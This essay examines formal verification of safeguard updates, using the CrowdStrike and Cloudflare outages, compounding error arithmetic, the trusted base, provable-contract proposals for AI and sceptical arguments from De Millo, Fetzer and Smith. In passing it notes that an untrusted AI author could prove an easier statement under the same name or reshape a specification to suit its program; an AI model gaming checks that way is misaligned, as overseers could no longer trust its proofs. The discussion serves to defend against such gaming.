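# Formal verification of safeguard updates and the trusted base that remains

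## What a safeguard update is and what a proof about it certifies

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine does what its designers intended. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025) defines it as the validation of software by unambiguous reasoning on rigorous mathematical models. In testing, by contrast, engineers run the program on chosen inputs and examine the outputs. Engineers have formally verified compilers, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems.

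A safeguard is a technical system meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as an interlock that stops a machine, a monitor that raises an alarm or an access control that keeps intruders out. People repair and replace safeguards as parts wear out, attackers find new methods and the surrounding plant changes. A safeguard that has to work for a thousand years or more will therefore go through many updates. The per-update error is the probability that a single update leaves the safeguard unable to do its job. Proof can lower this probability, but how far is disputed.

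### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Computers that received the update crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines, though many ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries and some emergency call systems stopped working. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), one member cited the insurer Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses; Bernardi and colleagues give $8 billion.

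The update was a content file, a set of patterns for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer, and contained no program code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February of that year, when the company added a new type of pattern. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the sensor's interpreter supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in field 21, so the interpreter never read that field. The patterns in the 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard. One of the new patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in field 21. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value from the list of 20, which meant reading from an invalid address. This crashed the whole operating system because the sensor runs in the system's innermost layer.

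CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to catch bad content files. It checked each file against the type definition, which listed 21 fields, and this file passed. Both the protective product and the check on it were therefore faulty. The interpreter also lacked a test that a requested field lay within the list, which the company added on 25 July, and CrowdStrike did not stage the release. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president of the company, told the hearing that such updates went to all customers in one session. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

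### How small errors add up

According to Meyers, the company released 10 to 12 content updates every day. At that pace, it would release 10,000 updates in under three years. A safeguard in a power station might be updated ten times a year and take 1,000 years to reach that number.

Suppose that every update has the same probability p of disabling the safeguard, and that the updates are independent. One update goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

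1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 10⁻⁴, or one failure in ten thousand updates, and n = 10,000, the probability of no failures is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.37, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63 percent. To keep that probability below 1 percent over the same 10,000 updates, p has to be about 10⁻⁶. The table gives other values, with a second column for 4 million updates, roughly a thousand years at CrowdStrike's pace.

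| Per-update error p | At least one failure in 10,000 updates | At least one failure in 4 million updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | practically certain |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | practically certain |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% | 98% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 33% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 0.4% |

CrowdStrike's history gives a very rough estimate of p in ordinary practice. Meyers testified that the company had gone a decade without such an incident. If it had released updates at the 2024 pace for all ten years (the pace may well have been slower), that would be about 40,000 updates and one disaster, or a p of around 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. An estimate based on one event is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. At that rate, and with no change to the company's process, the next 10,000 updates would have had a 22 percent chance of causing another disaster.

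The formula treats every update as a fresh error, a new chance of fault; a shared error, one fault behind many updates, compounds differently.

It also leaves out errors that develop over time. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the failure to a rounding error in the battery's clock that grew for as long as the system stayed on. After more than 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, enough to misplace the missile by several hundred metres. Nobody had installed anything faulty that day, and the Army had already written a correction, but the conditions of war delayed its delivery. The risk of such errors depends on elapsed time, however many updates there are. With a constant hazard of λ per year, the probability of failure after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).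 Updating less often reduces the errors that come with updates but not those that come with time, which it may make worse.

Some failures involve both an update and a change in the software's surroundings. Cloudflare, a company that routes and filters a large share of web traffic, had a major outage on 18 November 2025 after its engineers changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). A query in its bot-protection system relied on the unstated assumption that the database would list columns from one place only. After the change, the list contained duplicates, and the file that the query produced grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the limit of 200, which crashed the traffic-routing software. The file was an update, since the system generated a new one every five minutes, but the bot-protection software itself had not changed, only its surroundings. A proof resting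 on the old assumption would have remained mathematically correct but would no longer have applied to the network.

### A pump interlock and its proof

Software now does much of the work of interlocks, which used to be mechanical or electrical. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for safety functions that its predecessors performed in hardware. When operators changed the treatment settings quickly, two parts of the program could fall out of sync and leave the beam at high power without its protective target. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Bernardi and colleagues note that nobody had formally verified the code.

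A much simpler interlock is enough to show what such a proof involves. A controller must switch a pump off whenever the temperature goes above 80 degrees. Ten times a second it runs this program:

```
t := sensor reading
if t > 80 then pump := off
```

Only an operator can switch the pump back on, and if the reading is still too high the next cycle switches it off again.

The specification is the formal statement of what the system must do. Here it reads: for every cycle k, if the reading t(k) is above 80, then the pump cell contains "off" at the end of cycle k. (The "pump cell" is the place in memory that controls the relay.)

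The proof also needs a model of the machine, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. In the model, a comparison gives the right answer, an assignment changes the cell it names, and a cell keeps its content until the program writes to it. Everything that follows depends on these assumptions, even though they look too obvious to write down. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) insist in *BP* that a proof establishes properties of a formal model, and that whether the deployed system behaves like the model is an empirical question no proof can settle.

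The proof starts with an arbitrary cycle and an arbitrary reading. If the reading is 80 or lower, the specification requires nothing. If it is higher, then under the model the comparison is true, the program carries out the assignment, and the pump cell contains "off". No later instruction in the cycle writes to that cell, so it still contains "off" at the end. Because the argument doesn't depend on which cycle or reading was chosen, it holds for all of them, whereas a tester might have tried only 79, 81 and 200 degrees.

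A machine-checked proof is this same argument, written out so fully that a program, the proof checker, can check every step. The checker's core, called the kernel, makes the final decision to accept or reject the proof. The kernel can be small because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to the kernel of the proof system Lean, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion: the search for a proof may be arbitrarily complicated, provided that the result is in a small core language. Nobody therefore needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, because a correct kernel rejects a proof containing a mistake, whether it came from an engineer, a search program or an AI model.

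Suppose electrical noise keeps tripping the interlock, so an engineer updates the program to average the last four readings and compare the average with 80. If the readings are 70, 70, 70 and 85, the average is 73.75, and the pump keeps running although the current reading is too high. The old proof fails at the step from "the reading is above 80" to "the comparison comes out true", because the program now compares the average instead of the current reading. The proof cannot be repaired, because the statement is false for the updated program. A controller that installs only updates with an accepted proof will reject this one.

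The engineer might then propose a different specification, which requires the pump to be off once four readings in a row are above 80. The averaging program meets it, because the average of four numbers above 80 is also above 80, and the checker accepts the new proof. But the pump may now run for three tenths of a second longer. Someone who knows the pump has to judge whether it can withstand that, because the checker cannot determine it.

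Every update needs this treatment, however small. Murray and van Oorschot point out that changing a single line of code can invalidate large amounts of formal reasoning. The proof of the old version is therefore at best a starting point for proving the new one.

Even if CrowdStrike had replaced its validator with a flawless proof that each content file fits its type definition, the computers would still have crashed on 19 July. The definition listed 21 fields and the new pattern used the 21st, so the file did fit. A proof that the interpreter never reads past the end of its list would have failed, because the list held 20 values and the file requested a 21st. But somebody would have had to choose that statement to prove, and to build the model from the sensor's actual code instead of from the definition.

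### The trusted base

An accepted proof rules out one kind of error, a mismatch between the update and its specification, for every input. This is a considerable gain in large systems. Klein, who helped verify the operating-system kernel seL4, wrote in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation". Murray and van Oorschot quote the remark as a fair account of what proofs do for someone assessing a system. The assessor can examine what the proof depends on instead of reading the code.

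The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean that the safeguard works. It has four parts.

The specification may be wrong. Perhaps the pump fails at 75 degrees, and 80 was a copying mistake. Perhaps the sensor reports zero when its cable breaks, and the specification doesn't cover that case. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind.

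The proof checker may have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Such a bug could have let the averaging program pass under the old specification. For high-risk cases, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends checking each proof with several independently written kernels. It lists the assumptions that remain: the logic is sound, the program that coordinates the kernels works, the sandbox contains hostile code, and no single bug affects all the kernels.

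The hardware may fail in either the controller or the computer that checked the proof. In the controller, a stray particle can flip a bit in the pump cell just after the program has written "off". *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that anyone relying on a checked proof also trusts, to some degree, the hardware and operating system the checker runs on.

The environment may not match the proof's assumptions about other software, people, the physical world and the normal behaviour of a healthy chip. The sensor may have come loose, the relay contacts may have welded shut, or a technician may have bridged the interlock to finish a job. The compiler may have translated the program into the wrong machine instructions. Row-hammer attacks change memory cells without writing to them, even on chips that have no defect in the ordinary sense, which breaks the model's assumption that a cell keeps its content.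 Murray and van Oorschot distinguish assumptions that operators can enforce from assumptions about the world that they can only hope are true. For example, seL4's proofs about information flow require operators to switch off the normal delivery of interrupts from devices. Operators can check that setting, but nobody can configure a memory chip to be immune to undiscovered attacks.

A safeguard that lasts for millennia may also need a new trusted base from time to time, which would itself be an update.

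### Adding up what remains

The residual risk is the chance of failure that remains after the checker has accepted a proof. Write S, C, H and E for the events that the specification, the checker, the hardware or the environment lets the safeguard down between the installation of one update and the next. Defined in this way, H and E also take in the errors that arrive with time. If none of the four happens, the proof means what it should and the safeguard works. A failure therefore requires at least one of them, and

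P(failure) ≤ P(S) + P(C) + P(H) + P(E)

where all the probabilities refer to updates whose proofs the checker has accepted.

The four events are unlikely to be independent. The same hurried engineer may write a bad specification and overlook a bad assumption, and a hardware fault may make the checker fail. Even so, the sum of their probabilities is never less than the chance that at least one happens. For two events, that chance is P(S) + P(E) − P(S and E), so the sum can only be too high, however the events depend on each other. If each has a probability of 1 percent, the sum is 2 percent, and the chance of at least one is 2 percent if they never coincide, 1.99 percent if they are independent, and 1 percent if they always coincide. With four events, the chance lies between the largest term and the sum, so the sum overstates it by a factor of four at most. Multiplying probabilities is riskier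 when events are dependent. An engineer who multiplies the failure probabilities of two backup systems, because both must fail together, can badly underestimate the risk if one cause can disable both.

By the same reasoning, if each update carries a residual risk of at most p, the chance of any failure in n updates is at most n times p, whether or not the updates are independent. For 10,000 updates at one in a million each, the bound is 1 percent, almost exactly what the compounding formula gave.

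A target of 10⁻⁶ per update leaves an average of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for each of the four terms, and the total risk is at least as large as the largest term. If the checker, the hardware and the environment were perfect, but the specification of one update in 10,000 had an error that disabled the safeguard, the residual risk would be 10⁻⁴ per update. With independent updates, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 would be back at 63 percent, and improving the checker would not lower it.

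The environment term is the most awkward of the four because it includes everything that nobody thought to list under the others. The inequality holds whatever the sizes of the terms, but people disagree about those sizes. Optimists hold that engineers can reuse a small, heavily examined base across many updates, until the error per update is negligible. Critics answer that a proof only moves error from the program into the specification and the assumptions, where it is at least as common as before. Others, many of them assessors of safety-critical systems, treat an accepted proof as evidence that raises the probability that a system will never fail, but not to certainty.

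## The case that proofs can make update errors negligible

People who think proofs can bring the per-update error close to zero start from the fact that a machine-checked proof removes the need for an engineer to understand the update or a tester to guess which inputs matter. They would let anyone write the update and its proof, even an untrusted AI system, and accept the update only if the proof is verified by a program small enough for experts to examine thoroughly.

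### An untrusted author

The idea of guarding updates in this way dates from 1996, when George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code so that an operating system could accept extensions from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, for instance that an extension may read only certain parts of memory. Whoever writes the extension attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system then works out from the code it received which statement must be true, and checks that the proof establishes it. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the proof check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

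Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before one of them asked the question that exposed a gap, and Wiles needed another year to close it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its AI model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a machine-checked version in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, which would take someone reading a thousand lines an hour more than six working years to read, but nobody has to read it because Lean checks it. Lean accepted the proof on its three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. That comparison is essential when the author is untrusted, because they could otherwise prove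 an easier statement under the same name. For a safeguard, the theorem's statement would be compared with the approved specification.

The AI agents also lost track of the project in their early attempts, and leftovers from those attempts make up about 7 percent of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. They did no harm, because leftover lines cannot make a false theorem pass a correct kernel. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code, because a checker rejects invalid proofs.

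### From programs to the physical world

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument to machines, institutions and advanced AI. Their premise is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore demand proofs from an AI system whose workings and motives they don't understand, and check those proofs on cheap, reliable hardware.

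Tegmark and Omohundro propose provable contracts, which are secure hardware devices that permit an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. In the pump example, such a device would sit between the controller and the relay. They also describe a provable meta-contract, which governs how people create and change other contracts. This would sit in front of the controller's program memory and refuse any new program without a valid proof. It could also set rules for changing the specification itself, such as requiring a vote. A meta-contract is in effect a safeguard on safeguard updates that an engineer in a hurry could not skip.

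*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much assurance it gives. For world models, the scale runs from having no explicit model to having one formally verified as a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Nobody can supply a model of that highest grade today for anything as complicated as a power station.

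The certificate may give a probability instead of a flat yes. Suppose it states that, if the world model is right, the chance of an unacceptable effect is at most b. Then

P(unacceptable effect) ≤ b + P(the world model is wrong)

The verifier can reduce b as far as computing power allows, but it cannot affect the second term. For that term, the framework makes people write down their assumptions about the environment in a form that others can criticise and test. Nobody had written down the assumption about the database that led to the Cloudflare outage.

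Much smaller versions of this scheme already work. A prototype described in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* has a language model write programs in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. The tool attaches a condition to every call that could do damage, such as opening a file, and the model must prove that the condition holds. Users don't have to write any formal logic. In the case study, the model's first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens, was a program that provably avoids a common flaw in which a crafted file name leads out of the permitted folder. It helped a good deal that this flaw was well known and easy to state.

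### Errors that do not multiply

The table of compounding errors looked bleak because it treated every update as a separate source of error. If thousands of updates rely on the same checker and the same model of the machine, they share any fault in either. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes a similar point about effort: the checker and the execution model are built once and reused for every proof, and the statements specific to each program are much smaller than the proofs.

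The same holds for risk. Let q be the probability that the shared base contains a fault capable of disabling the safeguard, and let f be the probability of a fresh error at each update. Then the chance of any failure in n updates is at most

q + n × f

With q = 0.5 percent and f = 10⁻⁸, the bound for 10,000 updates is 0.51 percent. If each update instead carried its own independent 0.5 percent risk, at least one failure would be practically certain. The bound for 4 million updates is 4.5 percent, of which 4 percentage points come from the second term. On this view, engineers should move as much risk as they can from f to q, and then examine the shared base more thoroughly than any single update could justify.

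The bound assumes the base stays the same. If people replace it m times, and each new base has the same chance of a fault, the q term in the bound becomes (m + 1)q. One replacement per century over a thousand years would mean ten bases in all, and at half a percent each they would contribute up to 5 percent.

The trusted base must also survive physically. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that digital information can last almost without loss for as long as someone maintains it. Digital copies can be compared bit by bit, whereas paper and memory degrade and each copy inherits the mistakes of the last. Suppose nine sites each hold a copy, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of damage between comparisons. If the failures are independent, the chance that a majority of copies is damaged at once is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for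 three sites.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman extend the argument from storing information to preserving an institution's aims. Human institutions drift because their members die and successors reinterpret the founders' wishes. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the relevant work people do) could keep exact copies of the systems that understood its original aims, consult them in doubtful cases and compare every successor with them. If the major powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, they conclude, it could pursue its aims for millions of years and perhaps for trillions. They assume that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims given to them.

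A more modest version of the argument is enough for safeguards. The specification, the checker, the proofs and the rules for updating would all be digital texts, and error correction could keep them unchanged for millennia. It would also preserve any mistake in the specification, so the argument helps only if the trusted base was right at the start or there is a sound way to correct it.

### What a proof used to cost

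This approach works only if engineers can produce a new proof for every change. The proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. If an average update to a system like this took one percent of the original effort, or about ten weeks of an expert's time, ten thousand updates would take 2,000 person-years.

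When proofs are this expensive, people make exceptions for updates that look small or urgent. CrowdStrike's content file of 19 July looked both small and urgent, since it was a routine release meant to keep up with attackers. Waiting for a proof is also dangerous because the old flaw stays in service in the meantime, as it did in the Patriot battery whose correction was on its way. A proof that takes hours and costs little would remove most of the temptation to skip it. Engineers could also have a machine write a new proof after each change, which would leave them much less work maintaining old ones.

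### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The design avoided writing specifications from scratch by taking them from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzz tests on widely used open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds a library many semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof of it for the kernel of the proof system Rocq to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry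 Points* (2026) reports that each statement requires the compiled program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work covered 239 fuzz-test entry points and took a few weeks. Fuzzing could not have tested every input under 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The statement holds within a model in which each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, under a model of Linux, with a fixed memory budget and all its library code in one file. Leip reports that Anthropic acknowledges most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at startup to a different standard library, glibc. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points and do not rule out other bugs in the same libraries. Claude had to patch some programs before it could prove anything about them,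 and it could not prove some targets at all. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved targets, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the trusted components that were not yet public, and has invited others to check the work.

The two projects took a few weeks and 20 person-years, but they proved different things. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The shorter project proved the absence of crashes, which is a much weaker property. A pump controller that read the temperature and then did nothing would satisfy it.

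Even so, the weaker property would have helped CrowdStrike a great deal. A memory-safety proof excludes faults like that of July 2024. One such proof about the interpreter, with every possible content file as an input, would have protected the computers against crashes from all later content updates. CrowdStrike would not have needed another proof until someone changed the interpreter's code. This is perhaps the optimists' best practical argument, that one proof for all inputs can cover thousands of risky updates because it treats them as ordinary data. The proof would not have shown that each new pattern recognised the right attacks. The Falcon sensor, which runs inside Windows, is also well outside the model that Anthropic and Theorem used.

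Work on more common processors followed within days. On 30 October the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete run of a program, including glibc, on a 64-bit x86 processor under Linux. The project had begun in mid-September. Proofs are much harder on this platform. In Leip's comparison, the routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions in the simpler library musl on RISC-V, and 316 in the version that glibc selects on the x86 chip in question. The theorem assumes that particular chip, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up. Zellic, V12 and Anthropic all reason about the compiled machine code rather than the source code, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base.

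### A proof about what the software is for

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026, looked at more than the absence of crashes in libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal. It divides the work much as Necula and Lee had in mind. An AI agent under human guidance writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

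The theorems cover the security properties that the software is meant to provide. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again after an intruder loses access. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the initial handshake, and they apply to the unmodified code as compiled for ARM processors. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, nobody had previously connected such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation of a cryptographic protocol.

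The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, on top of some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. (Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives a figure of more than three million.) On the first figure, there are 250 lines that nobody needs to read for every line that somebody does. But 26,000 lines is about three times the length of the whole seL4 program, and a mistake in any of them might matter. The model of the ARM processor can be reused for other programs, so its faults would be shared errors. The statements about Signal would need to be reviewed whenever the protocol changed. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, so they leave out part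 of the library.

### The errors that must still shrink

The optimists' case therefore depends heavily on how often an update needs a new specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that this happens less often than one might expect. As a program grows, many new features rearrange existing ones without changing what they mean, so the new specification follows easily from the old. The company tested this on an extreme case, the translation of a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from Rocq to Lean. A tool automatically derived the specification of each translation from the original, and AI did the translating and proving. People spent about two days on the project, compared with the 2.75 person-years that Theorem estimates it would take by hand. Translation is the most favorable case possible, because the old version defines what counts as correct. But the old specification may itself be wrong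 when attackers find a new method or a plant gets a new kind of pump.

If the target is again at most a 1 percent chance of failure in 10,000 updates, split equally between the shared base and fresh errors, then the probability that the checker or the machine model contains a disabling fault must be no more than 0.5 percent over the safeguard's entire life. Optimists would try to meet this limit with several small, independently written kernels and scrutiny from everyone who uses the same base.

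The other half-percent has to cover every new failure that can arise over the 10,000 updates, which take a thousand years at ten updates a year. Even if errors in the specifications used none of this allowance, hardware faults and changes in the surroundings could together disable the safeguard at a rate of no more than 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or once in 200,000 years. Redundant hardware might achieve that for random faults. For the surroundings, the hope is that explicit world models and constant monitoring will expose a false assumption before it does harm.

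Specifications must meet a similar standard. If only one update in a hundred changes the specification, the thousand years will include 100 such changes. Even if the whole half-percent were allotted to them, at most one change in 20,000 could contain a disabling mistake. Making proofs easier to produce does not make these mistakes rarer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) work at the verification company Runtime Verification and welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, they observe that the bottleneck has already moved to specification and modelling, including the choice of assumptions.

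## The case that proofs only move the error elsewhere

Sceptics doubt that proofs make a system much safer, because mistakes in the specification and the assumptions remain. This view predates AI-written proofs by decades, and its main arguments come from three papers published between 1979 and 1988. People often conflate these arguments, although some hold up much better today than others.

### Proofs that nobody reads

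In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) start from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who find it convincing restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. This process tends to expose errors, but it can take a long time. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

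A proof about a program gets no such attention, because it is long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". They argue that the programmer can only take the proof on faith, since nobody will ever read it.

De Millo and colleagues were also wrong to think that no verifier would ever return "VERIFIED" for a real system. The 20,000-line proof they imagined looks small beside the 6.5 million lines that AI agents wrote about Signal's code. Their objection that nobody would read such a proof is also much weaker now that a kernel checks the steps. They themselves recommended building general structures that many people reuse and examine, and a kernel is one. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, complains that they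 compared sensible engineering with a form of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

Some of their other points don't depend on anyone reading proofs. Requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step. A proof that a program meets its specification is informative only if the two were independent. But when a design fails, engineers change the program with the specification in front of them, or change the specification to suit the program, as happened with the averaging pump controller. An AI system that writes both has even more opportunity to do this. Anthropic and Theorem partly avoided the problem by taking their statements from existing tests.

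Finding people to read the parts of the work that a kernel cannot check has also become a problem again. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that proofs need no outside review, but definitions, machine models and provers do. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the result and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, in a field that never had many reviewers. Keles would like people to drop the phrase and state which properties they proved of which program, and what they trusted without proof. The 26,000 lines of specification and processor model behind the Signal proofs are the kind of text that De Millo and colleagues expected nobody to read.

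### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. *Program verification* (1988) argues that the term "program verification" relies on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, which people can know about only from experience and never with the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

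Some computer scientists had invited this criticism. In 1969 Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote that people could in principle work out every consequence of running a program "in any given environment" from its text, by deduction alone. The logician Jon Barwise left out the quoted words when he cited the sentence twenty years later. After a reader restored them, Barwise replied that "environment" was also ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

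Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treats program proofs as ordinary applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also proves something about a model, and needs evidence that the model matches the real bridge. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build the machines and understand them well.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument that proofs only move the error elsewhere works only against someone who would abandon testing. The developers of seL4 still test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's timing and whether its interface is what they intended. But experience with software is a poor guide to how it will behave in new conditions. A good motorist can tell from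 a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. CrowdStrike's sensor ran for five months before a pattern used field 21 and triggered a crash.

A specification can even include hardware failure, as Ladkin (1996) shows in *Limiting Program Verification*. For the interlock, it would become "either the hardware has failed, or the pump is off when the reading is above 80". If the pump is then still running at 90 degrees, its owners know to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. This helps them find the fault but doesn't protect the pump.

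Fetzer's argument establishes that the hardware and environment terms of the residual risk are never exactly zero. It does not estimate their size, and a term of one in a billion is acceptable for a safeguard with a target of one failure in a million updates. Machine checking did not affect the argument, because Fetzer never denied that people could prove things about abstract programs.

### The moon over Greenland

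On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counterattack.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith says he thinks a correctness proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the program had done nothing wrong in terms of the designers' model, which did not include the moon.

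Smith places a model between every program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, but no theory of how the model corresponds to the world. A proof of correctness compares two formal texts, the program and the specification, both written in terms of the model. Smith would therefore call it a proof of "relative consistency". Simulations have the same limitation because they are built from the same kind of model.

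A program can provably meet its specification and still not do what its author wanted. Suppose a program has to factor a number C, and the specification asks for two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14, and a proof that this meets the specification would be sound. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14.

A missing condition in arithmetic is easy to add once someone notices it, but in Smith's other example, a contract for refrigerators, the list of conditions can never be complete. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and a volume of half a cubic metre, but forgets to rule out a refrigerator that flings out projectiles. Or a customer puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. People settle such cases with common sense, which a proof checker doesn't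 have.

Ladkin objects that Smith's argument does not apply to all programs. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is about mathematics itself, so there is no separate model that could fail to fit. Ladkin also argues, following the philosopher George Berkeley, that if people knew the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model resembled it. They evidently can in some cases, so they must have some direct knowledge of the world, which they could write straight into the specification. Ladkin still calls requirements "the logical weak point" and accepts that people may be unable to establish precisely whether a missile-warning system does what its users intended.

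How much Smith's argument matters therefore depends on what people want to prove. Engineers have good models of a computer's memory, so they can prove that a program never reads past the end of its list. Proving that a system raises an alarm only if an attack is real would also require a model of what the Soviet Union might do. A safeguard's purpose nearly always concerns the world outside the computer. Barwise also expected difficulty here, and wrote that modelling a computer, or the solar system, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a system's users. Of the three arguments, Smith's has weakened the least, because a proof checker works entirely inside the model and cannot check whether the model matches the world.

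### Systems designed to be provable

In 2024 Andrew Dickson used similar reasoning to criticize the proposals for provably safe AI by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. In one of his examples, engineers on the Mars rover Perseverance had used a formal tool to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but the tool could not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for some 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40.

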